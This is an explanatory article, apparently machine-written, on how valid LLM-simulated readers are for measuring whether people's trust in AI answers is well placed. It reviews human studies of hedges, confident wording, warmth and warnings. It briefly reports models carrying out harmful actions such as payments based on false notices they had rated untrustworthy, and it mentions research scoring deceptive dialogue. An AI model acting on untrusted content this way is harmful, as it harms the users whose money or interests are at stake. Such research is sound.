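# How valid simulated users are for measuring whether human trust is well placed

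## Well-placed trust and the simulated reader

A simulated reader is a language model asked to respond to a text as a person would. Researchers and AI developers use simulated readers to estimate whether people will believe an AI system's answers, act on them, or check them. The broader term "simulated user" also covers models that play a person through a whole conversation. The validity of such an estimate is the degree to which the simulated result supports the conclusion about people drawn from it.

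Suppose a person asks an AI system for the capital of Malawi and it replies, "I'm certain it's Blantyre." The capital is Lilongwe, but nothing in the reply's wording suggests a mistake. To measure how often people would believe the reply, an evaluator could show it to a few hundred people and count how many believe it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes a similar study that includes the Malawi question. Participants saw the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use the response or look the matter up later. The evaluator could instead show the reply to a second model and ask whether a person would believe it.

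Evaluators already use models in place of human readers. To select believable misleading texts for a misinformation study, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, score "how credible or believable the claim would feel to an average reader". Two people then rated 180 of the texts. The model's scores and the average human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.22, where 1 would mean identical ordering and 0 no relation. Some of that shortfall probably comes from the raters, whose own ratings correlated at only 0.44 and who were also guessing how an average reader would react rather than reporting their own reactions. Still, Kanaan and colleagues treat the score as a way to select texts, not as a measure of how deceptive the texts are.

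### Trust, reliance and being right

Research on AI advice distinguishes trust from reliance, though everyday speech calls both "trust", as Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers. Trust is the attitude that an AI's answer or advice can be depended on, and reliance is the observable act of using the answer. In an example from *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023), a physician who accepts a diagnostic system's prediction relies on it, but may have little or no trust in it.

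People also sometimes say they trust a system and then ignore it. Workload, self-confidence and a task's risk all affect reliance, so *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) warns against inferring behaviour from a questionnaire, or attitudes from behaviour. The warning applies equally when a simulated reader fills in a trust questionnaire.

*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) defines trustworthiness as the property of an AI system that justifies trusting it. For factual answers, trustworthiness depends mostly on how often the answers are right. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. By that standard, trusting an accurate system because it sounds friendly is unwarranted, even though it happens to do no harm. Trust is well placed when it is high where the AI is right and low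 where it is wrong. This is easier to measure than whether trust is warranted, because it doesn't require knowing why the person trusts the AI.

Measuring whether trust is well placed requires someone who knows which answers are right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many real decisions have no answer key, and that researchers often turn such decisions into well-defined ones so they can score them. That objection seems correct for questions like whether to change careers, but it is much less of a concern for factual questions like what the capital of Malawi is.

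The level of trust alone doesn't show whether that trust is well placed, because that also depends on how often the AI is right. Readers who accept 80% of an AI's answers probably trust it too little if it is right 99% of the time and far too much if it is right 30% of the time. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that when participants got no feedback on earlier advice, an assistant whose previous advice had all been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one whose previous advice had all been right.

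Calibration is the agreement between confidence and how often the answers are right, which a level of trust alone does not measure. If a well-calibrated system says it is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be correct. The confidence may be what the AI states or what a reader perceives, and one can be calibrated while the other is not. A reader can also be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which answers are wrong, for example by giving every answer a 75% chance of being right when the system is right 75% of the time.

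### Four outcomes

Any answer is right or wrong, and a person either uses it or doesn't. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, counted all four combinations in an experiment where 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. They chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. For the group that saw only the AI's overall verdict, the results per 100 answers, rounded, were these:

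| | AI right (75 answers) | AI wrong (25 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Person used the answer | 51 | 14 (overreliance) |
| Person did not use the answer | 24 (underreliance) | 11 |

Overreliance is using a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Out of 100 answers, people used 14 of the AI's 25 wrong answers (56%) and rejected 24 of its 75 right ones (32%). Underreliance looks like the bigger problem if both are counted per 100 answers, but only because the AI was right more often than it was wrong.

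The overall rate of use was 65 in 100, and that number hides nearly everything of interest. Write *a* for the share of answers that are right, *r* for the rate at which people use right answers and *w* for the rate at which they use wrong ones. Then

overall use = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

and many pairs of *r* and *w* give the same total. With *a* at 75%, people could reach 65 uses by accepting 65 right answers and no wrong ones, which would make 90 of their 100 decisions correct. They could also reach it by accepting all 25 wrong answers and 40 right ones, for 40 correct decisions. The actual participants managed 62. A simulated reader that reproduced the 65 exactly could therefore still be badly wrong about people's ability to spot errors. The gap between *r* and *w* is more informative, and in this group it was 12 percentage points.

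Another group in the experiment saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with an explanation. Use of the AI's answers rose to 74 in 100 and correct decisions to 67, but the gap between *r* and *w* barely moved, from 12 points to 13. The main difference was that people in this group agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, which raised their scores because it was usually right. Accepting every answer unread would have given 75 correct decisions, more than either group made.

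The table counts advice as "used" whenever the person's final verdict matched the AI's, even though some participants would have reached the same verdict alone. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes two stricter measures that start from an answer the person gives before seeing the advice. One is how often people switch to the AI's answer, and the other is how far they move towards it.

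### What readers go by

Wang and Hu (2026) point out in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* that people often have to decide whether to use an answer before they can verify it. Until then, they use the text to judge how sure the speaker is. Their impression, called perceived confidence, can depend on tone, epistemic markers and authority cues. Epistemic markers are phrases that signal how sure the speaker is, such as "I'm certain" or "maybe", and those that weaken a claim are called hedges. Authority cues are signs of expertise or standing, such as a title, a citation or a stated specialty. Perceived confidence may differ a good deal from how sure the speaker actually is.

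Markers strongly affect people. In the human experiment that Wang and Hu tried to reproduce, participants used 83% to 90% of answers that opened with strong markers and 6% to 15% of those that opened with weak ones, depending on the subject. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, people also read a plain statement with no marker as confident. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) notes that an answer's length and style also influence people, whatever its quality.

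Readers have good reason to trust a confident manner and a citation, because people who offer them often know the subject. But these cues help only to the extent that they vary with correctness, and language models can produce fabrications as fluently and confidently as facts.

### Three things to ask a model

The evaluator with the Blantyre reply can ask the second model three different questions, and it is easy to ask one and report the result as the answer to another.

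One concerns the model's own belief, in the loose sense of what it states as true. For example, a capable model will answer no when asked whether Blantyre is the capital of Malawi.

A simulated reader can also be asked how confident a statement sounds, regardless of whether it is true. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) prints a prompt for rating a statement's "linguistic assertiveness" from 0 to 1, on which "almost certain" should score above "very good chance". People can do the same task. Annotators in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) judged how confident an AI seemed in its answer from the phrasing alone, so "I'm certain it's Blantyre" should score near the top.

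The remaining question is what a described person would do. Wang and Hu showed models a question and the opening of an answer, then had them choose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Evaluators often add a persona prompt, which describes the person whose answer the model should give. The prompt can ask the model to act as that person or to predict their response. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) tried both on the same survey. One prompt told the model to "Answer as a real person with these traits", and another told it to "predict the most likely response this individual would provide".

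A tool's skill at judging how assertive a text sounds to people is poor evidence that it can judge how certain the model that wrote the text was. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that scores from a model built to measure assertiveness correlated at 0.55 with human perceptions of assertiveness, but at only 0.06 with the writing model's internal certainty.

A model's own beliefs can also distort its reading of someone else's words. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought something "probable". One headline said that scientists "conclude" that humans cause climate change, while the other said that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between vaccines and autism. The second headline misstates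 how sure the scientists in the passage were, even though most people would want a headline writer to doubt their claim.

Simulated readers seem least reliable at the step from a person's belief to their behaviour. In tests for *KnowledgeGain* (2026), a paper on what readers learn from science news, people answered 35% of questions correctly and 41% incorrectly, and said they didn't know for the rest. A model answering directly was right 92% of the time, and 90% when given personas. Its score came near the human one only after the researchers restricted what it could draw on, offered it a "don't know" option and changed how they sampled its answers.

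*HACHIMI-II* (2026) describes the same problem in simulated students as competence leakage, in which a model told to play a student keeps its own ability. That ability can be more useful when the model predicts a student's answers than when it plays the student. To predict that a student will find an average speed by averaging two speeds, a model has to know the correct method and how this student departs from it.

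Leakage would bias the Blantyre test toward understating overreliance. A simulated reader may reject the reply because its model has the correct answer, Lilongwe, and the evaluator would then record little overreliance on an answer that many people would have used. On a question where the second model makes the same mistake as the first, the simulated reader may accept the answer simply because it matches its own. In both cases, the result is weak evidence about the effect of the words "I'm certain".

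Even a good estimate of how much people trust a text would not show whether they would act on it. Kanaan and colleagues had five models rate false notices for credibility and then handle a user's request based on them, such as making a payment. The models went ahead with the harmful action in 27% to 99% of the cases they had rated untrustworthy. Leaving out the rating step raised harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average, so asking about credibility had changed the models' behaviour. The models were acting as assistants, not simulating people, which limits the parallel, but an evaluator who asks a simulated reader "do you trust this?" and then "would you use it?" should expect some of the same interference.

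### Why evaluators simulate people

Cost is the most common reason given for using simulated users. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes a growing body of work that replaces costly human studies with automated judgements. But a single study can cost fairly little. Mishra and colleagues paid 240 people £2.50 each, or £600 in total, for a median of 17 minutes' work, and the annotators in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* cost £980.

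Every new model or interface may word its answers differently, and Wang and Hu note that repeating a reliance study for each revision would mean recruiting new participants each time. Their main probability analyses took about seven minutes (0.122 hours) on one H100 processor. That figure excludes loading the models and much of their other computing, and the human study's total cost is unpublished, so the costs can't be compared directly. Some uses would be hard to run with people on any budget. For example, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses a separate model to supply the listener's beliefs when it scores dialogues for deception.

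Simulation also spares people from harmful text. A human experiment that tests whether confident falsehoods are persuasive has to show people such falsehoods. Jones and colleagues needed approval from an ethics board, a consent form that warned of deception, and a full debriefing, even though their questions were harmless puzzles about physics and probability. The case for trying a simulated reader first is stronger for false medical advice or instructions to send money, but a simulation that wrongly predicted people would not believe the text would also do the most damage on those topics.

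## How people respond to hedges, confident wording and warmth

Evaluators need data from real people to check whether a simulated reader responds as people do. Much of the human data on hedges and confident wording comes from versions of one trivia game, which measures something narrower than everyday reliance.

### A trivia game with the answers hidden

In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments, each with 50 people in the United States. In each round, a player saw a hard question and only the first few words of an AI agent's answer. For "What is the capital of Estonia?", the player might see "I'm certain it's...". The player then chose to rely on the answer or to look it up later. Relying on a right answer gained points, relying on a wrong one lost points, and looking it up scored zero. The points had no effect on pay.

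The opening words came from a list that some of the same researchers had already made of the markers nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic used most often in 2023. The models included GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2. For the game, the researchers sorted the markers into strong ("Undoubtedly it's"), moderate ("I believe it's") and weak ("It could be").

Players never saw the answers, so they could respond only to the question and the wording. The game therefore measures the effect of a marker well, but it can't show whether people spot mistakes, because players have no way to treat a right answer and a wrong one differently when the same words introduce both.

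The scoring also affects what a choice to rely means. In an earlier version of the game, a right answer earned one point and a wrong one cost one point. If a player thinks an answer has probability *p* of being right, relying on it is worth, on average,

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

points. A player who cares about the score should therefore rely on any answer that seems more likely right than wrong. The choice shows which side of one half the player's estimate falls on, and little about the exact probability they read into the words. Looking an answer up also costs nothing in the game. Outside it, a search takes time, so people may well accept more answers than these players did.

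One of the experiments compared five subjects, with questions from MMLU, a standard test of models' knowledge. Wang and Hu later used its results as their human benchmark. The table gives the percentage of answers that players relied on:

| Subject | Strong markers | Moderate markers | Weak markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 90.1 | 58.5 | 14.6 |
| Abstract algebra | 87.0 | 59.8 | 12.0 |
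| Philosophy | 89.1 | 52.7 | 6.2 |
| World religion | 83.9 | 51.0 | 6.8 |
| Law | 83.3 | 49.6 | 7.3 |

Wording affected reliance much more than subject did. Replacing a weak marker with a strong one raised reliance by 75 to 83 percentage points, while the largest difference between subjects for any one type of marker was about 10 points. Still, players relied on weakly worded answers about twice as often in mathematics as in law. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people think of computers as good at calculation and extend that belief to chatbots. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

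Moderate markers are the hardest case to interpret. An average near 55% could mean that every player was torn, or that some players nearly always accepted "I believe it's" while others nearly always refused it. The researchers' earlier study suggests the second, because some of its participants seemed to rely on moderate markers and others did not. A simulated reader could match the average but miss this split.

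### Friendly greetings and earlier answers

Another *REL-A.I.* experiment tested warmth. Each player dealt with two agents that used the same markers, but one opened half its answers with a greeting. The greetings raised the agent's warmth ratings by 33% on average and its competence ratings by 8%, but reliance rose by only 1.7 percentage points. "I'm happy to help!" had the largest effect, raising warmth ratings by 49% and reliance by 2.9 percentage points, while "I'm here to help" had no significant effect on reliance.

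The paper's abstract reports a much bigger effect, with people relying 30% more on agents they perceived as more competent. That figure comes from grouping players by how their impressions of the greeting agent and the other agent differed, then comparing reliance across the groups. Reliance and perceived competence had a correlation of 0.96, but this was across groups of people who had formed different impressions. Players also rated the agents at the end, so some may have rated an agent as competent because they had relied on it a lot. The smaller number is the better estimate of how a friendly greeting affects reliance.

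The remaining experiment tested how an agent's other answers change the meaning of a marker. Players answered the same 30 geography questions with each of two agents, one that mixed strong and moderate markers and one that mixed moderate and weak ones. They relied on the more confident agent's moderately worded answers 52.4% of the time and on the less confident agent's 57.4% of the time. (Elsewhere the paper gives 49% and 54%, the same gap.) For "I'm pretty sure it's", the difference reached 20%. The phrase probably sounds doubtful when the agent's other answers say "I'm certain" and fairly sure when they say "it could be".

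Players preferred the more confident agent. They rated its competence 3.35 out of 5, against 2.45 for the less confident agent, and 74% wanted to work with it again, against 39.8% for the other. But they used the less confident agent's moderate answers more, so an evaluator who relied on players' preferences to predict which agent's moderate answers they used more would have been wrong.

### No marker at all, and the effect of early mistakes

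In *Relying on the Unreliable*, which supplied the markers for *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found epistemic markers in only 5% of the nine models' answers when the prompt didn't ask for any. They then gave 25 people 106 rounds of the hidden-answer game with questions about capital cities. Players relied on nearly 90% of both strongly worded answers and plain statements such as "The answer is...", but on only about 10% of weakly worded answers. So an evaluator who tests only answers with markers will miss the most common kind of answer, which has none.

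When the researchers prompted the models to express their certainty, 47% of the confidently worded answers were wrong. These were 2023 models answering hard multiple-choice questions, and newer models do better, but how people respond to confident wording doesn't depend on the model's error rate.

The same paper also tested how people respond when they can learn from feedback. Three new groups of 25 played 50 rounds each, and this time they saw the full answer and then found out whether their choice had been correct. Half the answers were wrong. For one group, strongly worded answers were always right and weakly worded ones always wrong. These players started well and improved. After 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the strongly worded answers and almost none of the weakly worded ones.

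For another group, five of the answers in the first 20 rounds were confident and wrong. Players relied on these 73% of the time. From round 21 on, the markers were perfectly reliable, so following them would have given a perfect score, but players chose correctly in only 86% of those rounds. They also relied on weakly worded answers more often, 9% of the time compared with 3% for players who had seen no such errors. The last group saw five answers that were hesitant and right. At first they did worse than the group shown confident errors, choosing correctly 66% of the time against 76%, but they recovered to 98% once the markers became reliable.

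These results suggest that confident errors do more lasting damage than needless hedging. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had only 25 people. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove people who weren't trying. This probably makes the players look more skilled than typical users, but it is less likely to explain why one group recovered and the other didn't.

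### The same game in other languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, the 2025 study that asked about the capital of Malawi, repeated the game with bilingual players. It compared English with French, German and Japanese, with 45 people for each language pair. Each person answered 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language. The markers came from GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Paid annotators judged how strong GPT-4o's markers sounded, and classifiers trained on those judgements labelled Llama's.

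Players relied on answers with strong markers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The English figure pools all the bilingual groups, so the fairest comparison is between the same person's choices in two languages. On that comparison, German speakers relied on answers with strong markers less in German than in English, and French speakers treated French and English markers roughly alike. Japanese speakers relied on answers more in Japanese than in English, whatever the strength of the marker.

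The Japanese result matters because GPT-4o hedged often in Japanese. Weak markers made up 59% of the markers it produced, in line with how Japanese speakers tend to talk. Readers have reason to discount hedges that are routine politeness, so frequent hedging may not protect them much. An evaluator who applied the English results to Japanese readers would overestimate how much caution a Japanese hedge produces.

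The study also combines the human and model results into an "overreliance risk":

risk = (share of strongly worded answers that people rely on) × (share of strongly worded answers that are wrong)

For GPT-4o in English this is 66.3% × 11.3%, or about 7.5%. In Japanese it is 78.9% × 14.9%, or about 11.7%. The formula assumes that people use wrong answers as often as right ones. This assumption holds in a game that hides the answers, but a reader who sees the answer may recognise some mistakes, so the real risk could be lower. The formula also covers only strongly worded answers, which were less common in Japanese.

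The English rate of 66% is well below the 83% to 95% of the time that players in *REL-A.I.* relied on strong markers. The two studies used different phrases, people and ways of sorting markers by strength, and any of these could explain the gap. There is no single rate at which people rely on confident wording, and a simulation that closely matches one study will miss the other by 15 points or more.

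### Hedges in answers that people can check

Outside the game, people see whole answers and can check them. In *I'm Not Sure, But...*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges under those conditions in September 2023. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group got no AI help, while the others saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had generated in July 2023, four right and four wrong.

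Of the three groups that saw AI answers, one saw no added hedges. In the second group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". In the third, half opened with a general hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like...". The rest of each answer stayed the same.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
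| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Intention to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

First-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. General hedges had effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. People with access to the unhedged AI were less accurate than people without AI, probably because the AI replaced their own research. They searched the web for 19% of their answers, compared with 93% in the group without AI.

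Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones, yet the hedges still helped. In an exploratory analysis, they attribute the gain to people using fewer of the AI's wrong answers. Hedges probably helped by making people check. In the first-person group, web searches rose from 23% for unhedged answers to 34% for hedged ones, and a search is more likely to overturn a wrong answer than a right one. Random hedges could not help anyone in the hidden-answer game, because it doesn't involve checking. A simulated reader that can't look things up would therefore miss much of the effect of hedges.

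The evidence that first-person hedges work better than general ones is weaker than the headline result suggests. The two hedged groups didn't differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. In the general group, people agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones, while in the first-person group the drop was smaller, from 79.5% to 73.4%. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" may lower people's opinion of the whole system, including the answers it doesn't hedge. They also reduced people's ratings of their intention to use the system again, which fits this explanation.

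### Longer explanations and the two gaps

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o with the models' own confidence, measured as the probability each model assigned to its answer. They call the difference between the two the calibration gap. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each measure separates right answers from wrong ones.

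People who saw the models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy better. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, which their usual explanations didn't convey.

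In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants rated genuine AI answers as more confident than hallucinations, which are fabricated answers, and hallucinations as more confident than refusals. Perceived confidence can therefore carry some information about correctness, but readers may still find a hallucination confident enough to use.

### Who seems to be speaking

The speaker's identity changes how confident the same behaviour seems. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) report seven experiments with 52 to 113 participants each, and call the result an "illusion of confidence" in AI.

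In the basic version, participants watched an agent decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident they thought the agent had been on a slider from 0 to 100. The agent was supposedly another person in half the trials and a robot in the other half, but the same statistical model generated the choices, errors and response times of both. Participants rated the robot's confidence at 54.2 on average and the person's at 45.7.

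The difference persisted when the researchers varied the set-up. With faster, more uniform response times, the robot scored 64.2 and the person 52.1. When the researchers called the machine a "computer algorithm" and removed the pictures, it scored 56.8 and the person 48.0. The gap was smaller on a quiz about which of two countries had more people, at 63.2 against 59.1. In a further experiment, participants made their own choice and then saw advice that sometimes contradicted it. They switched more often when the advice supposedly came from an algorithm.

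When the task was judging emotions in faces, there was no overall difference between human and machine. This suggested that people's beliefs about what machines are good at caused the effect, and the last experiment tested this directly. Participants first watched one algorithm get 79% of choices right and another get 54% right. When both then got 65% right, participants still rated the first as more confident (58.9 versus 55.1).

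These participants watched a robot or an algorithm make choices and read no chatbot text, so the size of the effect for written answers is unknown. The mechanism probably carries over, however, because it depends on what people already believe about AI. It would also help explain why players in *REL-A.I.* relied on answers about mathematics more than answers about law. If so, human benchmarks will go out of date. Most of the experiments in this section date from 2023 and 2024, and as people's beliefs about AI change, the same "I think it's" may come to sound more or less sure.

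### Better ratings, same behaviour

A higher rating for an AI adviser doesn't mean that people will act differently on its advice. The clearest case is a donation experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation if they won, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, while others discussed it with nobody. After exclusions, the experiment had 572 people, including the human advisers.

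People rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (by 0.92 standard deviations), and as more rational and more convincing by similar amounts. But average donations did not differ significantly between the groups. They were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. The data were about five times more likely if AI and human advice had the same effect on donations than if the effects differed.

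Part of the explanation is that the AI and human advisers recommended similar amounts, so trusting one more than the other couldn't pull people towards a different answer. When advisers named a figure, which happened in 64% of AI chats and 33% of human ones, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisers' £35.90. Trusting one adviser more could still have made people follow its advice more closely, but there is no sign of that. Donations after talking to the AI were, if anything, further below the suggested amount.

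When Maier and colleagues asked the same model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. An evaluator who used that answer to predict either the model's advice or people's donations would have been very wrong.

Only 64% of the people in the experiment who talked to a human believed they were talking to one, although the main results were the same among those who believed it. The experiment also can't show whether the extra trust in the AI was well placed, because a donation has no correct amount.

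*Lost Before Translation* (2026) found a similar split with written texts. The researchers passed a text from one AI to the next many times, then asked people to compare the original with the final version. People found the final version more credible, trustworthy and convincing, whether the original was hedged or assertive, but their behavioural intentions didn't rise to match. They also rated the hedged text's level of confidence as more appropriate after the retelling (4.74 compared with 3.72), although the retelling had made it more assertive. Asking people how appropriate a text's confidence sounds is therefore a poor substitute for checking that confidence against the evidence.

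People's reports of their own behaviour can be unreliable too. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, participants clicked the linked sources for 31% to 35% of the AI's answers, depending on the group, but for 64% to 72% they said they had based their decision on reading those sources. Some may have counted reading the links' titles as reading the sources. If an evaluator asked a simulated reader "would you check the source?" and compared its answers with people's questionnaire answers, the two could agree closely and still overestimate checking by a factor of two.

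### Warnings that reduce reliance

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways to reduce overreliance on AI by making people more cautious. Their 400 participants received advice from GPT-4o. One method added a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". Another highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The third removed the final answer from the advice, so participants had to work it out from the remaining argument.

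Participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of objects in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw the advice and then answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right about half the time. Bo and colleagues counted only the cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. On the logic questions, people switched to the AI's answer at these rates:

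| | Ordinary advice | Disclaimer | Highlighted words | Answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| AI wrong | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |

Removing the answer and highlighting both cut overreliance significantly. They also seem to have made people reject more good advice, though this effect wasn't statistically significant on these questions. It was clear in the jar task. With ordinary advice, people moved their estimate at least slightly towards the AI's estimate in 91% of cases where that would help and 85% where it wouldn't. Removing the final figure lowered these rates to 67% and 57%. Highlighting lowered the rate at which people adopted a helpful estimate in full from 47% to 30%.

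The disclaimer did best on the logic questions. Bo and colleagues divide the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice. A ratio of 1 means people can't tell the two apart. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62, which is encouraging for such a simple measure. But it had no significant effect on the ratio for the jars, and the improvement on the logic questions only just reached significance (p = .04) in a study that made many comparisons without correcting for them. People may also stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer.

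Whether a cut in reliance is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. Take the highlighting results at face value. For every 100 disagreements in which the AI is right, people would accept 14 fewer good answers, and for every 100 in which it is wrong, they would accept 18 fewer bad ones. If *a* is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, the change in good decisions per 100 disagreements is

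18 × (1 − *a*) − 14 × *a*

which is positive only when *a* is below about 56%. At the 50% used in the experiment, highlighting gains 2 good decisions. With an AI that is right in 90% of disagreements, it loses about 11.

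## What a simulated reader has to get right

How good a simulation has to be depends on the claim an evaluator wants to make with it. A simulated reader could correctly predict that highlighting an AI's doubtful words lowers reliance, but to decide whether to highlight them, the evaluator also needs to know how many good and bad answers people would stop using. The direction of the difference might be enough for choosing which of two warnings to try out on people first.

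### Six ways to match people

| What the simulation matches | In the case of hedges | A claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Whether a hedge raises or lowers reliance | "Hedging makes people more cautious" |
| Order | Which of several hedges lowers reliance most, next and least | "This is the best of our five disclaimers" |
| Size | How many points a hedge takes off reliance | "The hedge prevents more mistakes than it causes" |
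| Level | What share of hedged answers people use | "People would use 14 of every 25 wrong answers" |
| Spread | How much people differ from each other | "One reader in five accepts nearly everything" |
| Individual | What a particular person does | "This user needs a stronger warning" |

A simulated reader that relies on answers at the same rate as people in every condition will also get the order, direction and size right, because all three follow from the rates. But getting any of those three right doesn't guarantee that the rates are right. In *REL-A.I.*, players relied on 90% of strongly worded mathematics answers and 15% of weakly worded ones. A simulated reader that relied on 40% and 30% would get the direction right, but the size and both rates badly wrong.

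Spread needs separate evidence, because an average can hide a split between people, as it may have done for moderate markers.

A simulation can predict individuals fairly well and still misrepresent the group. Suppose each of 100 people has a 70% chance of using an answer. The best prediction for each person is that they will use it. A simulation that always predicts this will be correct for about 70 people, but it will put the group's rate of use at 100% instead of about 70%.

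### Ranking two systems backwards

Evaluators often want to know which of two AI systems leads people into more mistakes. A simulated reader with the right sense of direction can get this wrong, and a short formula shows how. Sort a system's answers into classes by their wording, such as confident and hedged. For each class, let

- *w* be the share of the system's answers that fall in the class
- *p* be the share of those answers that are right
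- *a* be the rate at which people accept them
- *s* be the rate at which the simulated reader accepts them.

Then *w*(1 − *p*) is the share of all answers that are in the class and wrong. Adding up over the classes gives

overreliance among people = Σ *w*(1 − *p*)*a*

The simulated figure has *s* in place of *a*, so the simulation's error is

Σ *w*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *a*)

This formula, like the "overreliance risk" formula, assumes that people accept right and wrong answers in a class at the same rate. When people can check the answers, *a* and *s* should be the rates for wrong answers only.

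In an invented example, people accept 90% of confident answers and 10% of hedged ones, while the simulated reader accepts 40% of the confident answers and 30% of the hedged ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong answers | 12 | 4 |
| Hedged wrong answers | 8 | 26 |
| Wrong answers that people use | 11.6 | 6.2 |
| Wrong answers that the simulated reader uses | 7.2 | 9.4 |

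People overrely on A nearly twice as much as on B, but the simulation ranks B as more dangerous. It underestimates total overreliance on A by 4.4, because A's mistakes are mostly confident, and overestimates the total for B by 3.2, because B's are mostly hedged. An evaluator who relied on the simulation would choose A, the system that misleads more people.

This ranking depends on the ratio between the two acceptance rates. A has 8 more confident mistakes than B and 18 fewer hedged ones, so A ranks worse only if the reader accepts confident answers more than 2.25 times (18/8) as often as hedged ones. The ratio is 9 for people and 1.33 for the simulated reader. A simulated reader that accepted half as many answers as people do in each class (45% of confident answers and 5% of hedged ones) would get both rates wrong but still rank the systems correctly.

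The simulated reader's errors can also cancel out. A third system with 8 confident and 20 hedged mistakes would score 9.2 with both people and the simulated reader. An evaluator who happened to check the simulation on that system would find perfect agreement, and might then trust the simulation to compare A with B.

A simulated reader that ignored wording entirely would accept the same share of every system's mistakes. It would therefore rank systems by their number of wrong answers, which the evaluator already knows from the answer key. Competence leakage pushes simulated readers towards ignoring wording.

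The same simulated reader will err in the opposite direction on underreliance, where the error is Σ *wp*(*a* − *s*). If it is too sceptical, it will understate overreliance and overstate underreliance.

### Direction and size in experiments

The broadest evidence on whether simulations respond as people do comes from social science experiments, few of which concern AI. It is fairly encouraging about whether simulated effects go in the same direction as human ones. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) reran 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 in place of the participants. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. An evaluator who asks whether hedges work less well in mathematics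 than in law is asking about an interaction. The simulations also did worse on topics such as race, gender and ethics.

More worryingly, the simulations produced a significant effect in 68% to 83% of the experiments where people had shown none. That is about as often as they reproduced real effects, so a significant simulated result is very weak evidence that people would respond at all. Cui and colleagues point out that simulated data are less noisy, so some of these may be real effects that the human studies missed. But the simulated effects were also two to three times as large as the human ones, and that much inflation will make many trivial differences significant. For example, a simulation might well show a substantial effect for friendly greetings, which raised reliance by 1.7 percentage points in *REL-A.I.*

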